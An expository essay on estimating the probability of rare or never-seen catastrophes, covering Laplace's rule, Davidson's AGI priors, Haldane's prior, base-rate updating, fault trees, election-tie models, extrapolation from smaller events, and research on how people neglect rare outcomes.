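Two other classes set upper limits. Davidson put the annual chance of AGI below 1/130 by assuming that only two past developments had transformed work and society as much as AGI would. For the other limit, Davidson applied the same method to every transformative technology that scientists were trying to build in 2020. With ten such projects, a first-year probability above 1/100 would have predicted more breakthroughs in the next decade than Davidson thought plausible. The last class, well-known mathematical conjectures, had the best data but resembled AGI the least. Mathematicians had resolved these conjectures at a rate of about 1 in 170 a year.

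Davidson settled on 1/300, with a range from 1/1,000 to 1/100. This gave a 4% chance of AGI by 2036, with a range of 1.5% to 9%. Davidson thought all four arguments were fairly weak and that a reasonable person could differ by a factor of three or more. Epoch AI's *Grokking “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”* (2022) points out that the choice of reference classes greatly affects the conclusion.

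The record can help a little in choosing between first-trial probabilities. Suppose a forecaster in 1956 thought 1/10, 1/100 and 1/1,000 equally plausible. Sixty-four years of failure were unlikely if 1/10 was right, so by 2020 its weight would have fallen from 33% to 7%, while the weight of 1/1,000 would have risen to 56%. The chance of AGI by 2036 would then have been 5.4%, compared with 9.5% if the weights had stayed equal. But a forecaster who started with equal weights on 1/1,000 and 1/10,000 would have ended with 49% and 51%, because 64 years of failure were almost certain under either probability, even though one is ten times the other.

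Davidson also defined trials by effort. Counting each 1% increase in the total years of work by AI researchers as a trial gave a central estimate of 8% for 2036, because the field was growing much faster than most. Counting each 1% increase in the largest amount of computing power used to develop an AI system as a trial gave 15%. Combining these with the yearly count, and starting with a 10% probability that AGI is impossible, Davidson estimated an 8% chance of AGI by 2036, with a range of 1% to 18%, and a 20% chance by 2100.

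The method counted past failures to build AGI but deliberately left out evidence about how close researchers were. Davidson calculated that if nobody had built AGI by 2025, the chance by 2036 would fall from 8% to 4.6%. The drop would be the same whether AI systems had improved enormously in those five years or not at all.

### Allowing for the event to be impossible

Laplace's rule assumes that the event in question is possible. *J. B. S. Haldane's Rule of Succession* (Wagenmakers, Zabell and Gronau, 2023) illustrates the problem with this assumption using Goldbach's conjecture, which states that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. Mathematicians had checked the conjecture up to 4 × 10^18 without finding an exception, but Laplace's rule would still give only an even chance that an equally long run of further numbers would contain none. Jeffreys wrote that such low confidence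 "does not correspond to my state of belief or anybody else's".

In 1932 the British scientist J. B. S. Haldane proposed a different prior. He gave a probability of 1/2 to the hypothesis that the event is impossible and spread the other 1/2 evenly over all values of p from 0 to 1. A record of n trials without the event is certain if the event is impossible, and has a probability of 1/(n + 1) under the uniform prior if it is possible. After such a record, the odds in favour of impossibility are therefore (n + 1) to 1, so the probability that the event can happen at all is 1/(n + 2). If it can, Laplace's rule gives it a chance of 1/(n + 2) on the next trial. The overall probability of the event on the next trial is the product of the two, 1/(n + 2)².

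If q is the initial probability that the event is impossible, and Laplace's rule applies otherwise, the chance of the event on the next trial after n trials without one is (1 − q)/((n + 2)(nq + 1)). With q = 50%, this is 1/144, or 0.7%, after ten trials, compared with 8.3% under Laplace's rule. After a hundred trials it is about 1 in 10,400, compared with 1 in 102. Much smaller values of q also have a large effect. After a hundred trials, q = 10% reduces Laplace's 0.98% to 0.08%, and q = 1% reduces it to 0.49%.

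Under Haldane's prior, the unit of counting matters again, even for long records. Over several trials, the prior gives Laplace's probability divided by n + 2. The chance of a black ball in the next century falls from 90.5% to about 1 in 4.4 million if the urn is counted in billions of dollars of output, and to about 1 in 4,400 if it is counted in trillions. With a smaller unit, the uniform half of the prior implies that a black ball should appear sooner, so the same uneventful history is stronger evidence that black balls are impossible.

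Allowing for the possibility that the event is impossible lowers the estimate much less when the first-trial probability is low. Davidson tested an initial weight of 20% on AGI being impossible. With a first-trial probability of 1/10, that weight rose to 67% by 2020, which cut the chance of AGI by 2036 from 18% to 5.9%. With 1/300, the weight rose only to 23%, and the chance fell from 4.2% to 3.2%. Most of the drop under Haldane's prior therefore comes from pairing impossibility with a rival hypothesis under which the event should have happened almost immediately.

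Whether the hypothesis that an event is impossible deserves any weight depends on the event. It deserves none for the use of nuclear weapons in war, which has already happened. Haldane's formula would still give it half the prior. After 81 years without nuclear use, the formula would put the chance for next year at about 1 in 6,900, about 83 times lower than Laplace's. Giving impossibility some weight is more reasonable for an accident that may break a law of physics, but the case for impossibility then comes from the physics, and the count of years without an accident adds little to it.

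### When the trials are not alike

These formulas assume that the chance is the same on every trial. Baum (2022), in *Assessing Natural Global Catastrophic Risks*, shows how they can go wrong when the chance changes. A common rule for a record of n years without a failure estimates the annual risk as 1/(3n). Humans have existed for about 200,000 years, so the rule puts the chance of extinction from natural causes at about 2 in a million a year. For nuclear weapons, which were 77 years old in 2022, it gives about 4 in 1,000.

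Baum argues that the first figure is of little use for judging the danger to modern civilization. Asteroids and volcanic eruptions may be about as frequent as ever, but people now depend on global economic systems and infrastructure that an eruption could disrupt. Civilization of any kind has existed for only about 10,000 years. Using 10,000 years in the formula raises the estimated annual risk to about 3 in 100,000, and modern global civilization has a much shorter record.

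The higher figure for nuclear weapons needs just as much care, because a short record allows for a high risk but isn't evidence of one. The formula would give 4 in 1,000 for any technology that had gone 77 years without a global catastrophe, even a harmless one.

Including years from before a technology existed can make almost any estimate of its dangers negligible. To estimate the chance of AGI being built, Davidson considered starting the count in 1956 or 2000. He also considered 1650, when philosophers began trying to represent rational thought with symbols, and 5000 BC, on the argument that people have always tried to automate their work. The table shows the chance of AGI by 2036, given that it had not been built by the end of 2020.

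| Start of the count | First-trial probability 1/2 | First-trial probability 1/100 | First-trial probability 1/300 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2000 | 43% | 12% | 4.8% |
| 1956 | 20% | 8.9% | 4.2% |
| 1650 | 4.1% | 3.3% | 2.3% |
| 5000 BC | 0.23% | 0.22% | 0.22% |

With a first-trial probability of 1/300, moving the start from 1956 to 2000 makes little difference, because neither 20 nor 64 years of failure would be surprising. Starting in 5000 BC gives about 0.2% whatever the first-trial probability, but this counts a Bronze Age year as much as a modern one. Davidson therefore gave earlier years less weight, in proportion to population, economic growth or technological progress. The nearly 7,000 years before 1956 then count as 139 to 220 modern years, depending on the measure, and a first-trial probability of 1/300 gives an estimate of about 3%.

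Growing effort has the opposite effect, because it makes future years count for more than past ones. Suppose the work on a problem has long doubled every ten years. If this continues, the next ten years will contain about as much work as all previous years combined. If each unit of work has the same unknown chance of success, Sevilla and Erdil's formula gives a 50% chance of success in the next decade. It would have given the same answer in every previous decade, however many failures there had been. A long record of failure is weak evidence against success when most of the work is still to come.

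Davidson got a 71% chance of AGI by 2036 when he applied Laplace's rule and counted each researcher-year as one trial. He preferred to count each fixed percentage increase in total research as a trial, because he thought each further step in a technology tends to take more research than the last. If research grows at a steady percentage rate, this method gives the same number of trials every year, so a year of failure decades ago counts as much as a recent one.

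The chance of success can also rise because a project has several stages. Nobody could have built AGI in 1957 if it required ten advances, each depending on the one before. Davidson simulated such a model, setting the chance of success in the first hundred years to match the simpler model's. The annual chance started close to zero and overtook the simpler model's after about 50 years. From then on the two differed by a factor of about two or less, because the simulation included no information about how many of the ten advances researchers had already made.

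For catastrophes, the relevant exposure is usually how much people use a technology and what they use it for. Ten years of running three experimental reactors is poor evidence about the risk of running four hundred commercial ones for a year. Counting reactor-years corrects for the number of reactors, but only if the new ones are about as safe as the old ones.

### The choices compared

Suppose a technology has been in use for 50 years without a catastrophe, and a forecaster wants to estimate the probability of at least one in the next ten years. The table starts with Laplace's rule, using yearly trials, and then changes one choice at a time.

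| Choice | Chance in the next ten years |
|---|---|
| Count use, which has doubled every decade and will do so again | 51% |
| Count only the last ten years, because earlier versions were too different | 48% |
| Laplace's rule, counting all 50 years | 16% |
| The same, counting in decades | 14% |
| Jeffreys's prior | 8.7% |
| Add 150 years from before the technology existed | 4.7% |
| Start with a first-year probability of 1/1,000 | 0.9% |
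| Put half the prior on impossibility and spread the rest evenly | 0.3% |

Starting the count later or measuring exposure by something that is growing fast raises the estimate. Starting earlier lowers it, as does choosing a prior with a lower first-trial probability, fewer virtual successes or some weight on the catastrophe being impossible. The same record can therefore produce a high or low estimate, and an unexpectedly low one may come from a poor choice of start date or prior.

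Counting years from before the technology existed is a mistake, and figures for past use are often available. The first-trial probability and the weight on impossibility are harder to settle, and they account for the two lowest results. Fifty years without a catastrophe cannot determine either, so a forecaster has to rely on the records of other technologies or on knowledge of how this one could fail.

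## When knowledge of causes should outweigh the record

John Locke told of a king of Siam who called a Dutch ambassador a liar for saying that water in Holland sometimes froze hard enough to bear an elephant. In *Of Miracles* (1748), David Hume described an Indian prince who similarly refused to believe reports of frost. Hume thought the prince "reasoned justly", because frost was unlike anything he had experienced and only very strong testimony should have convinced him. But Hume added in a note that nobody in India could know from experience what water does in a cold climate, and that the people of Sumatra, who had never seen water in a Muscovy winter, could not be sure what would happen to it there.

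The prince had a long record but no exposure, because every day he remembered was too warm for water to freeze. Comparing cool days with hot ones would not have helped him either because, as Hume pointed out, water stays liquid down to the freezing point and then turns solid, rather than hardening gradually as it cools.

Hume took a stricter view of miracles, which he defined as violations of the laws of nature. Against these, he wrote, "uniform experience amounts to a proof". Richard Price, a minister and an early writer on insurance mathematics, disagreed. Price had prepared Thomas Bayes's essay on probability for publication after Bayes died. According to *Richard Price, the First Bayesian* (Stigler, 2018), Price wrote roughly half of the essay himself, including all the numerical examples, to refute Hume, though he said this openly only in 1767. Price argued that if a solid lands on the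 same face in a million throws, it will very probably, but not certainly, do so on the next. With a uniform prior, the chance is 1,000,001/1,000,002.

The gap between that figure and certainty matters because ordinary evidence can make a one-in-a-million event probable, but no evidence can raise a probability of zero. Suppose a newspaper reports that ticket 417,203 won a lottery with a million tickets. If the paper prints the right number 99% of the time, and its errors are equally likely to be any other number, a reader should be 99% sure that this ticket won. The ticket had only a one in a million chance beforehand, but the paper would almost never have printed that number if another ticket had won.

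Relying on the record alone can also give too much probability to an event that the causes make very unlikely. Laplace warned against judging the sunrise by the rule of succession alone for this reason. Applied to 5,000 years of sunrises, the rule gives an even chance that the sun will fail to rise at least once in the next 5,000 years. Someone who knows why the sun rises can be far more confident that it will keep rising, because all the evidence for the laws of motion counts as well as the number of mornings. Winkler and colleagues similarly advise statisticians who have a record with no events to put all the available information into the prior, because "it is better to be candid than conservative".

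### Updating a base rate

Bayes's rule shows how much a piece of evidence should change a base rate. It is easiest to use with odds, the probability that an event will happen divided by the probability that it won't. The new odds are the old odds multiplied by the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of seeing the evidence if the event will happen divided by the probability of seeing it if the event won't.

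Suppose one dam in 1,000 fails within ten years, and inspectors find muddy seepage at half of the dams that later fail but at only 1% of the others. Seepage is then 50 times as likely at a dam that will fail. Of 100,000 dams, 100 will fail, 50 of them with seepage, and 999 of the 99,900 others will also have seepage. The probability that a dam with seepage will fail is therefore 50/1,049, or about 4.8%. Although seepage is strong evidence, most dams that have it will not fail within the ten years.

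| Evidence | Likelihood ratio | Chance of failure |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 0.1% |
| Seepage, if 10% of sound dams have it | 5 | 0.5% |
| Seepage, if 1% of sound dams have it | 50 | 4.8% |
| The same, and a second sign that doubles the odds | 100 | 9.1% |
| The same, and an independent second sign as strong as the first | 2,500 | 71% |

The last row is right only if the second sign is new evidence. If a second engineer reports the same seepage, the chance of failure is still 4.8%, and a forecaster who multiplies the odds by 50 again will wrongly arrive at 71%. This mistake is easy to make with a new technology, because ten experts who warn of a danger may all be relying on the same argument.

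To raise a base rate of 1 in 1,000 above 50%, the evidence must be about a thousand times more likely to appear if the event is coming than if it isn't. It must therefore appear in fewer than one in a thousand of the cases where nothing happens. A plausible story about how a machine could cause a disaster is far too weak, since people can tell such stories about many harmless machines. A tested physical mechanism can be strong enough, as the physics of nuclear fission was for the atomic bomb.

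Inspectors could learn the likelihood ratio for seepage by studying dams that had failed. For an event that has never happened, there are no such cases, so forecasters have to estimate its probability from related events that have happened.

### Multiplying the steps

If a catastrophe requires several steps, a forecaster can estimate the chance of each step, given that the earlier ones have happened, and multiply these chances together. Suppose that each year one laboratory in 500 accidentally infects a worker with a dangerous virus, and one in ten of these infections spreads widely. Each laboratory then has a 1 in 5,000 chance of causing an outbreak each year, even if no such outbreak has ever occurred.

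Records exist for the first of these steps. *Modeling the effects of routine screening for accidental lab-acquired infections* (2026) cites more than 50 documented accidental exposures to high-consequence pathogens between 1975 and 2016. Some led to outbreaks, including three of SARS in Singapore, Taiwan and Beijing in 2003 and 2004. The second step is harder to estimate for a lab-modified virus that has never escaped.

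Researchers who used this method to study experiments on dangerous flu viruses reached very different results. *Gain-of-Function Research* quotes Daniel Rozell's comparison of two estimates. Marc Lipsitch and Thomas Inglesby used infection records from high-security laboratories and estimated that each laboratory had a 0.01% to 0.1% chance per year of causing a pandemic. Ron Fouchier, who had carried out experiments of this kind, started from the same data but allowed for the special precautions in his own work. He estimated one pandemic every 33 billion years, more than three million times rarer than the low end of their range. *An Analysis and Evaluation of Methods Currently Used to Quantify the Likelihood* (Beard, Rowe and Fox, 2020), a survey of published estimates of catastrophic risks, notes that both estimates came from the same simple model. The shared infection records could not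 show how much the precautions helped.

Multiplying further can add assumptions. *Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity* starts with a consultancy's estimate that accidents in this type of research in the United States have a 0.002% to 0.1% chance of causing a pandemic each year. It doubles the estimate to include deliberate misuse, then multiplies it by four, assuming that a quarter of the research is American. The factor of four is also right only if laboratories elsewhere are as safe as American ones. The result is 0.016% to 0.8% a year, and the top of the range is still 50 times the bottom.

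Treating steps as independent when they share a cause can make a risk look far too small. Suppose two safety barriers each fail once in 100 trials. If the failures are independent, both barriers fail together once in 10,000 trials. But if a tenth of the first barrier's failures come from something that also disables the second, such as a power cut, both fail about once in 900 trials. Engineers use diagrams called fault trees to combine many possible chains of failure, as they did for the space shuttle and nuclear reactors. A fault tree that leaves out a shared cause can also make the risk look far too small.

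Multiplying can also exaggerate the uncertainty. As Beard and colleagues point out, it is unlikely that every step will fall at the extreme end of its range. Suppose a forecaster gives a range for each of four steps, with the top ten times the bottom. Multiplying all the low figures and then all the high ones gives results that differ by a factor of 10,000. If the errors are independent and follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, an equally reliable range for the product spans only a factor of 100.

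### Modelling the process

No single vote has ever decided an American presidential election. After about 50 elections, Laplace's rule gives a chance of 1/52 that the next one will end in a tie. *Estimating the Probability of Events That Have Never Occurred* (Gelman, King and Boscardin, 1998) puts the chance that one voter would decide the 1992 election at about 1 in 10 million, nearly 200,000 times lower.

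A forecasting model for US presidential elections, fitted to state results from 1948 to 1988, used predictors such as polls, economic growth and each state's past votes. It gave a probability for each possible result in each state, so it can be used to estimate the chance of an exact tie even if there has never been one. For 1992, the model predicted that the Democrats would get 51.5% of the national vote, with a standard deviation of 5.6 percentage points. This implies about a 6.9% chance of a result between 49.5% and 50.5%. With 92 million voters, that band contains about 920,000 possible vote counts, so the chance of any particular one, including a tie, is about 1 in 13 million.

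The president is elected state by state, so one vote matters only if the voter's state is tied and its electoral votes would decide the national result. Gelman and colleagues estimated the chance that a state's electoral votes would be decisive if that state were tied. The assumption of a tie matters because a tie in a state as strongly Republican as Utah would probably mean that the Democrats were winning easily elsewhere, so Utah's electoral votes would make no difference. A voter in Vermont, a small and more moderate state, had about a 1 in 3.5 million chance of deciding the election.

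Gelman and colleagues checked the result with a much simpler calculation. In 18% of past state results, the Democratic share was between 48% and 52%. For a state with two million voters, this implies a chance of about 1 in 444,000 that one vote would decide the state. In two of 11 presidential elections, a shift of 50 electoral votes would have changed the winner, which implies a chance of about 1 in 55 that a state with ten electoral votes would be decisive. Multiplying the two gives roughly 1 in 25 million, consistent with the model's average over all the elections.

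Elections to the House of Representatives suggest that the frequency of near-ties is a good guide to the frequency of ties. Of 20,597 contests between 1900 and 1992, 585 had a margin below 1,000 votes, 293 below 500, 49 below 100 and 6 below 10. The number of contests falls roughly in proportion to the margin, with no sign that this pattern changes as the margin approaches zero.

A theoretical model that uses no data can be as misleading as a bare count of past events. Earlier researchers often relied on theory alone and treated voters as if they were tossing coins. In a state with 160,000 voters, coin tosses would make the result vary by only about an eighth of a percentage point, but forecasts for individual states were actually wrong by about three points.

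The risk analyst Jim Hammitt later objected that a record of zero is no harder to analyse than any other if the process consists of repeated trials with the same chance of success. Gelman replied, in *Estimating the probability of events that have never occurred*, that the result would still depend heavily on the prior. He preferred to use data on more common events that come before the rare one, such as a state finishing within 10,000 votes of a tie, and suggested that near misses could be used in the same way for environmental hazards.

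The method's weakness is that its answer depends on the model, especially when the event is far from anything in the data. For the landslide elections of 1964, 1972 and 1984, the estimated chance of a decisive vote fell to one in hundreds of millions. Gelman and colleagues trusted these exact figures less, because they depended on how the model treated extreme results. Election forecasters can at least test their models every few years. *What is the probability your vote will make a difference?* (Gelman, Silver and Edlin, 2012) again found a chance of about 1 in 10 million in the four states where a vote mattered most in 2008. A forecaster who models a catastrophe from a new technology may have no similar series of results.

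### Extrapolating from smaller events

If large disasters have the same causes as small ones, the number of small ones gives some idea of how often a large one will happen. Clauset and Woodard (2013), in *Estimating the Historical and Future Probabilities of Large Terrorist Events*, used this method to ask how surprising the attacks of September 11, 2001 were. Their data covered 13,274 deadly terrorist attacks from 1968 to 2007. They removed the attack on New York, which killed 2,749 people according to their source, and fitted curves to the rest. The deadliest remaining attack had killed about 500.

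One of the curves was a power law, in which each doubling of the death toll reduces the number of attacks at least that deadly by the same proportion. On this curve, about 38% of the attacks that killed at least ten people killed at least 20, and about 38% of those killed at least 40. Extended further, the curve gives an attack that kills at least ten people about a 1 in 2,600 chance of killing at least 2,749, the death toll in New York. There were 994 such attacks, so the expected number at least as deadly as the one in New York is 0.38. The chance of at least one is 1 − e^(−0.38), or about 32%.

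Clauset and Woodard then refitted the curve to thousands of random resamples of the data and tried two other types of curve. Depending on the curve, the chance of at least one such attack in the 40 years was between 11% and 35%. They concluded that the attack was not a statistical outlier, even though it was nearly six times as deadly as the next largest.

All three curves fitted the smaller attacks acceptably, so the data could not show which was right, but they differed about threefold at 2,749 deaths and would differ more at higher numbers. A forecast also requires an estimate of how many attacks there will be. For 2012 to 2021, Clauset and Woodard put the chance of another attack as large at 4% to 12% if there were 400 deadly attacks a year, 19% to 46% if there were 2,000, and 64% to 94% if there were 10,000.

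They also assumed that the process producing the attacks would stay the same. A new weapon could break this assumption by killing far more people than the older weapons in the data. Similarly, the Indian prince could not have predicted ice from his experience of cool water. Extrapolation is more reliable when the larger event needs nothing new, as with a bigger flood on the same river.

### When the argument may be wrong

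All these methods can produce very small probabilities, and a forecaster then has to ask whether the reasoning itself is sound. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, express the problem with a formula:

P(X) = P(X|A)P(A) + P(X|not A)P(not A)

X means the catastrophe happens, and A means the argument about it is sound. P(X|A) is the probability of the catastrophe if the argument is sound, the figure a risk report normally gives. The second term of the formula adds the risk that remains if the argument is wrong.

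Suppose a report puts the chance of a catastrophe at one in a billion. A reader thinks there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that its argument is flawed and, if it is, a 1 in 1,000 chance of catastrophe. The overall probability is then just over one in a million, about a thousand times the report's figure. Nearly all of it comes from the possibility of a mistake, so lowering the report's figure would hardly change the total.

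A 1 in 1,000 chance of a serious flaw is not especially pessimistic. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between 0.1% and 1% of medical papers if they all received as much scrutiny as those in the leading journals. Errors can come from the theory, the way a model applies it or the calculations. In 1954, for example, American scientists expected the Castle Bravo nuclear test to yield 4 to 8 megatons. It yielded 15 because their model left out a reaction involving one form of lithium.

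Ord and colleagues applied the formula to the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator near Geneva that had not yet begun its experiments. Some critics feared the collider would create a black hole that would swallow the Earth. In reply, the physicists Giddings and Mangano made three arguments. Several theories imply such a black hole would evaporate almost at once. If it did not evaporate, it would probably keep an electric charge, and the Earth would already have stopped and captured similar black holes created by cosmic rays. If stable black holes could lose their charge, they would either grow too slowly to matter or would already have destroyed dense stars that astronomers can still see.

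The second and third arguments use knowledge of causes to find a better record. The collider had no history, but cosmic rays had been producing the same kind of collisions, many of them more energetic, for billions of years. The comparison works only if the two sets of collisions are alike in every way that matters. Cosmic rays hit matter that is nearly at rest, so whatever they create moves away fast. Particles that collide head-on can leave slower and perhaps more dangerous products, and physicists had to allow for this difference. An earlier safety study of an American collider had a flaw that nobody noticed until the machine had run for five years.

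Ord and colleagues thought that three arguments made the case for safety much stronger, because each covers the possibility that the previous one is wrong. If two independent arguments each have a 1 in 1,000 chance of failing, the chance that both fail is one in a million. But they did not think the safety report settled the question. With 6.5 billion lives at stake, an acceptable limit of 1,000 expected deaths would require a probability of disaster below about 1.5 in 10 million. Even if the whole safety case had only a 1 in 10,000 chance of being wrong, the chance of disaster if it was wrong would have to be below 0.15% to meet this limit. They saw no good reason to assume it was that low.

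Their conclusion depends heavily on this last probability, P(X|not A), which they admit is the hardest to estimate. If a safety argument is flawed, a forecaster has to return to the probability they would have given without it, using a base rate and any other evidence, because the flaw doesn't show that the danger is real. If the forecaster counts 30 earlier accelerators that caused no disaster, Laplace's rule gives a chance of 1/32, or about 3%, which is 20 times the limit. If the forecaster instead uses a first-trial probability of one in a million, on the grounds that new machines hardly ever threaten the planet, the expected number of deaths from a flawed argument is below one. The formula shows why the base rate matters but can't be used to decide which of these estimates is right.

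One objection is that this reasoning would forbid everything, since nobody can completely rule out that dropping a pencil will destroy the world. Ord and colleagues answer that, without a plausible mechanism, not dropping the pencil is just as likely to destroy the world, so the two risks cancel out. They also apply the formula to their own paper. If there is a 90% chance that they are wrong and readers should take a report's estimate of one in a billion at face value, the 10% chance that they are right still raises the overall estimate to about one in 10 million.

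The formula limits confident predictions of disaster in the same way. Suppose someone argues that a new technology has a 99.9% chance of destroying civilization, and the base rate for comparable technologies is 1%. A forecaster who thinks the argument has an 80% chance of being sound should put the risk at about 80%. One who gives it a 5% chance should put the risk at about 6%, most of which comes from the argument. Even if the base rate were one in a million, the second forecaster would still have to put the risk at about 5%.

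## How short records and missing observers hide rare events

When an argument about a danger proves unsound, a forecaster has to rely on the historical record, and a short record usually contains no examples of a rare event. Suppose an accident has a 1% chance of happening each year, independently of other years. The chance of 50 years without an accident is 0.99^50, or 60.5%. The chance of exactly one accident is 30.6%, and the chance of two or more is 8.9%.

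Suppose an accident has a 1% chance of happening each year, and a forecaster estimates that chance by dividing the number of accidents in a 50-year record by 50. The estimate will be zero if there were no accidents, 2% if there was one, and 4% or more if there were several. These estimates average 1% across all possible histories, but the forecaster has only one history to work from. In about three histories out of five the estimate is zero, and in the others it is at least twice the true chance.

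After 50 years without an accident, Laplace's rule gives 1/52, or 1.9%, which is nearly double the true chance. This is the lowest estimate the rule can give from 50 years of data, so its estimate for this accident is too high whatever happened in those years. The error is much larger for rarer events.

| True annual chance | Share of 50-year records with no event | Laplace's 1.9% as a multiple of the true chance |
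|---|---|---|
| 5% | 7.7% | 0.4 |
| 1% | 60.5% | 1.9 |
| 0.1% | 95.1% | 19 |
| 0.01% | 99.5% | 192 |

Whether an empty record leads people to underrate a risk depends on how they use that record. Waiting for a longer one is slow, and few technologies stay the same for long enough. An event with a 1% annual chance takes about 69 years to reach an even chance of having happened at least once, and about 300 years to reach a 95% chance.

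Near misses can add information to a short record. Beard and colleagues describe a proposal by the catastrophe modeller Gordon Woo for using them, with asteroids as the example. If asteroids of a certain size have a 0.4% chance of striking the Earth each year, a century of data has a 67% chance of containing no strike. Suppose asteroids of that size pass within a certain distance 25 times as often as they hit. The century should then contain about ten such passes, and dividing the number of passes by 25 gives a usable estimate of how many strikes to expect in a century. Astronomers can calculate the ratio of passes to strikes from geometry and gravity. Nobody can calculate how many near misses to expect for each catastrophe from a new technology, so that ratio is a matter of judgment.

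### What people do with a small sample

Doctors and parents can have different impressions of the same risk. *Decisions From Experience and the Effect of Rare Events in Risky Choice* (Hertwig, Barron and colleagues, 2004) cites a figure of about one seizure for every 14,000 children given a combined vaccine against diphtheria, tetanus and whooping cough. Parents can read that figure, but a doctor who has vaccinated 1,000 children has a 93% chance of never having seen such a seizure, and so may give the risk less weight.

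Hertwig and his co-workers tested this idea on 100 students at the Technion in Haifa, who chose between two gambles at a time for small amounts of real money. Half the students read a description of each gamble. The other half saw two unlabelled buttons, and each press showed one outcome drawn at random from the gamble behind that button. They could make as many of these free practice draws as they liked before choosing which gamble to play for money. Each student faced three of the six problems, so 25 people in each group answered each one. The table shows how many chose the first option.

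| First option | Second option | Chose first after reading | Chose first after sampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% chance of losing 32 points | Certain loss of 3 | 36% | 72% |
| 80% chance of losing 4 | Certain loss of 3 | 72% | 44% |
| 80% chance of winning 4 | Certain win of 3 | 36% | 88% |
| 10% chance of winning 32 | Certain win of 3 | 48% | 20% |
| 2.5% chance of winning 32 | 25% chance of winning 3 | 64% | 12% |
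| 20% chance of winning 4 | 25% chance of winning 3 | 64% | 44% |

Students who sampled chose as if the rare outcome mattered less. They were twice as willing to risk a large, unlikely loss, but less willing to try for a large, unlikely prize. The average difference between the groups was 36 percentage points. Each percentage comes from only 25 people, so the figures are rough, and the difference in the last row could easily be due to chance.

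Many of these students rarely or never saw the rare outcome. They made a median of 15 draws, seven or eight from each button, and 78% saw the rare outcome less often than its true probability implied. In the problem with the 32-point loss, 12 of the 25 students saw the loss less often than expected, and all 12 chose the gamble. Of the other 13, six chose it.

Fox and Hadar (2006), in *"Decisions from experience" = sampling error + prospect theory*, argued that these choices need no special psychological explanation. If 100 people sample two gambles eight times each, one with a 2.5% chance of 32 points and the other with a 25% chance of 3, about 73 of them will see only zeros from the first and at least one win from the second. Those people have good reason to choose the second.

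Fox and Hadar reanalysed the original choices, replacing the true probabilities with the frequencies each student had actually seen. Most choices then fitted prospect theory, Kahneman and Amos Tversky's account of decision making, in which people give small probabilities too much weight, not too little. In a replication with 46 students, they also asked participants to estimate how often each outcome had appeared. The estimates were accurate, with a median correlation of 0.97 with the frequencies the students had seen. Fox and Hadar concluded that unlucky samples explained almost the whole effect.

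Later experiments complicated this conclusion. Wulff, Mergenthaler-Canseco and Hertwig, in *A Meta-Analytic Review of Two Modes of Learning and the Description-Experience Gap* (2018), combined more than 70,000 choices by over 6,000 people. When people decided for themselves how long to sample, they never saw at least one possible outcome in 36% of trials. Choices made after reading a description of the options differed from choices made after sampling them by an average of 9.7 percentage points on one common measure and 13.4 on another. The difference was about 20 points when one option was certain, and much smaller when both were risky.

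Wulff and his co-authors found that small samples were the largest cause of the difference but not the only one. In experiments that reduced or removed sampling error, the average difference was still 14.8 points. In two of them, people drew a fixed number of outcomes without replacement, so that everyone saw each outcome in its true proportion, and differences of 18.7 and 22.7 points remained. In two others, each person in the reading group received the frequencies that someone in the sampling group had seen, and the differences were only 4.8 and 10 points. This second method can understate the difference. If the sampler never saw the prize, the reader has to choose between a certain zero and a certain win, so the sampler and the reader will both choose the win.

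Wulff and colleagues also examined the 3,681 trials in which the observed frequency happened to be within a tenth of the true probability, and the difference persisted there too. These results don't give a reliable percentage for the share of the difference due to unlucky samples, because the experiments used different problems and the remaining difference ranged from 3.5 to 26.1 points.

Glöckner, Hilbig and colleagues, in *The reversed description-experience gap* (2016), found the opposite effect in two reanalyses and three new experiments. Once they controlled for sampling error, people gave rare outcomes more weight after sampling than after reading a description. The type of problem may explain part of the conflict, since the pattern differs when both options are risky. The evidence is strong that people neglect rare events they have not encountered, but it is much less certain whether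 they neglect those they have encountered about as often as the true probability implies.

Olschewski et al. (2023) note in *The future of decisions from experience* that most of these experiments used a simplified choice between two options, with numbers as feedback. The students pressing the buttons also had no other source of information. In *A Description–Experience Framework of the Psychology of Risk*, Hertwig and Wulff (2021) extend the distinction to dangers such as pandemics and cyberwarfare, which people can learn about from warnings as well as from experience.

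Descriptions can push estimates the other way. *Facts vs. Fears* (Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein, 1980) compares people's estimates of annual US deaths from various causes with the actual numbers. People estimated that botulism killed 183 Americans a year, when it killed about two, and that tornadoes killed 564, when they killed 99. They estimated about 7,000 deaths from strokes, which killed more than 200,000. Random errors would produce some of this pattern, because a guess about a number close to zero has little room to be too low. But people also overestimated dramatic causes in particular, and newspapers covered those causes most.

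People who rely on their own experience can underestimate the risk of rare disasters. The geographer Robert Kates found in 1962 that people managing property on flood plains worried about losses only up to the size of recent floods, and called them "prisoners of their experience". If a new technology has caused no disaster but features in many frightening stories, people could underestimate its risk by relying on experience or overestimate it by relying on the stories.

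### Causes missing from the list

If there is no useful record, engineers can list the ways a system might fail and estimate how likely each is. In 1978 Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein tested whether people notice when such a list is incomplete. They showed people a fault tree of reasons a car might not start, with branches for the battery, starting system, fuel system, ignition system, engine and mischief, plus a seventh for all other problems. People estimated how many of every 100 failures belonged to each branch.

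Other groups saw trees with three of the six named branches removed. They should have moved the failures from those branches to "all other problems", but they left most of them out of that category, even though the instructions warned that the named categories probably did not cover everything.

| Group | "All other" with full tree | "All other" if people had allowed for the missing branches | "All other" with branches missing |
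|---|---|---|---|
| Students, without starting, ignition and mischief | 7.8% | 46.8% | 14.0% |
| Students, without battery, fuel and engine | 7.8% | 61.1% | 22.7% |
| Mechanics, without starting, ignition and mischief | 6.0% | 44.1% | 21.5% |

The students instead gave larger shares to the branches they could see. When the starting, ignition and mischief branches were missing, for example, the battery's share rose from 26% to 43%. A second study found the same effect, and people who saw a shortened tree also gave a lower overall probability that a car would fail to start. Underestimating the overall probability is the more serious error when estimating the risk of a catastrophe, because it lowers the total as well as misplacing the causes.

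The mechanics had about 15 years of experience on average. Slovic and colleagues describe them as almost as insensitive to omissions as ordinary people. That seems a little harsh, since the mechanics moved about 41% of the missing share to "all other problems", while students who saw the same shortened tree moved 16%. But the mechanics still missed more than half, and their two groups had only 13 and 16 people.

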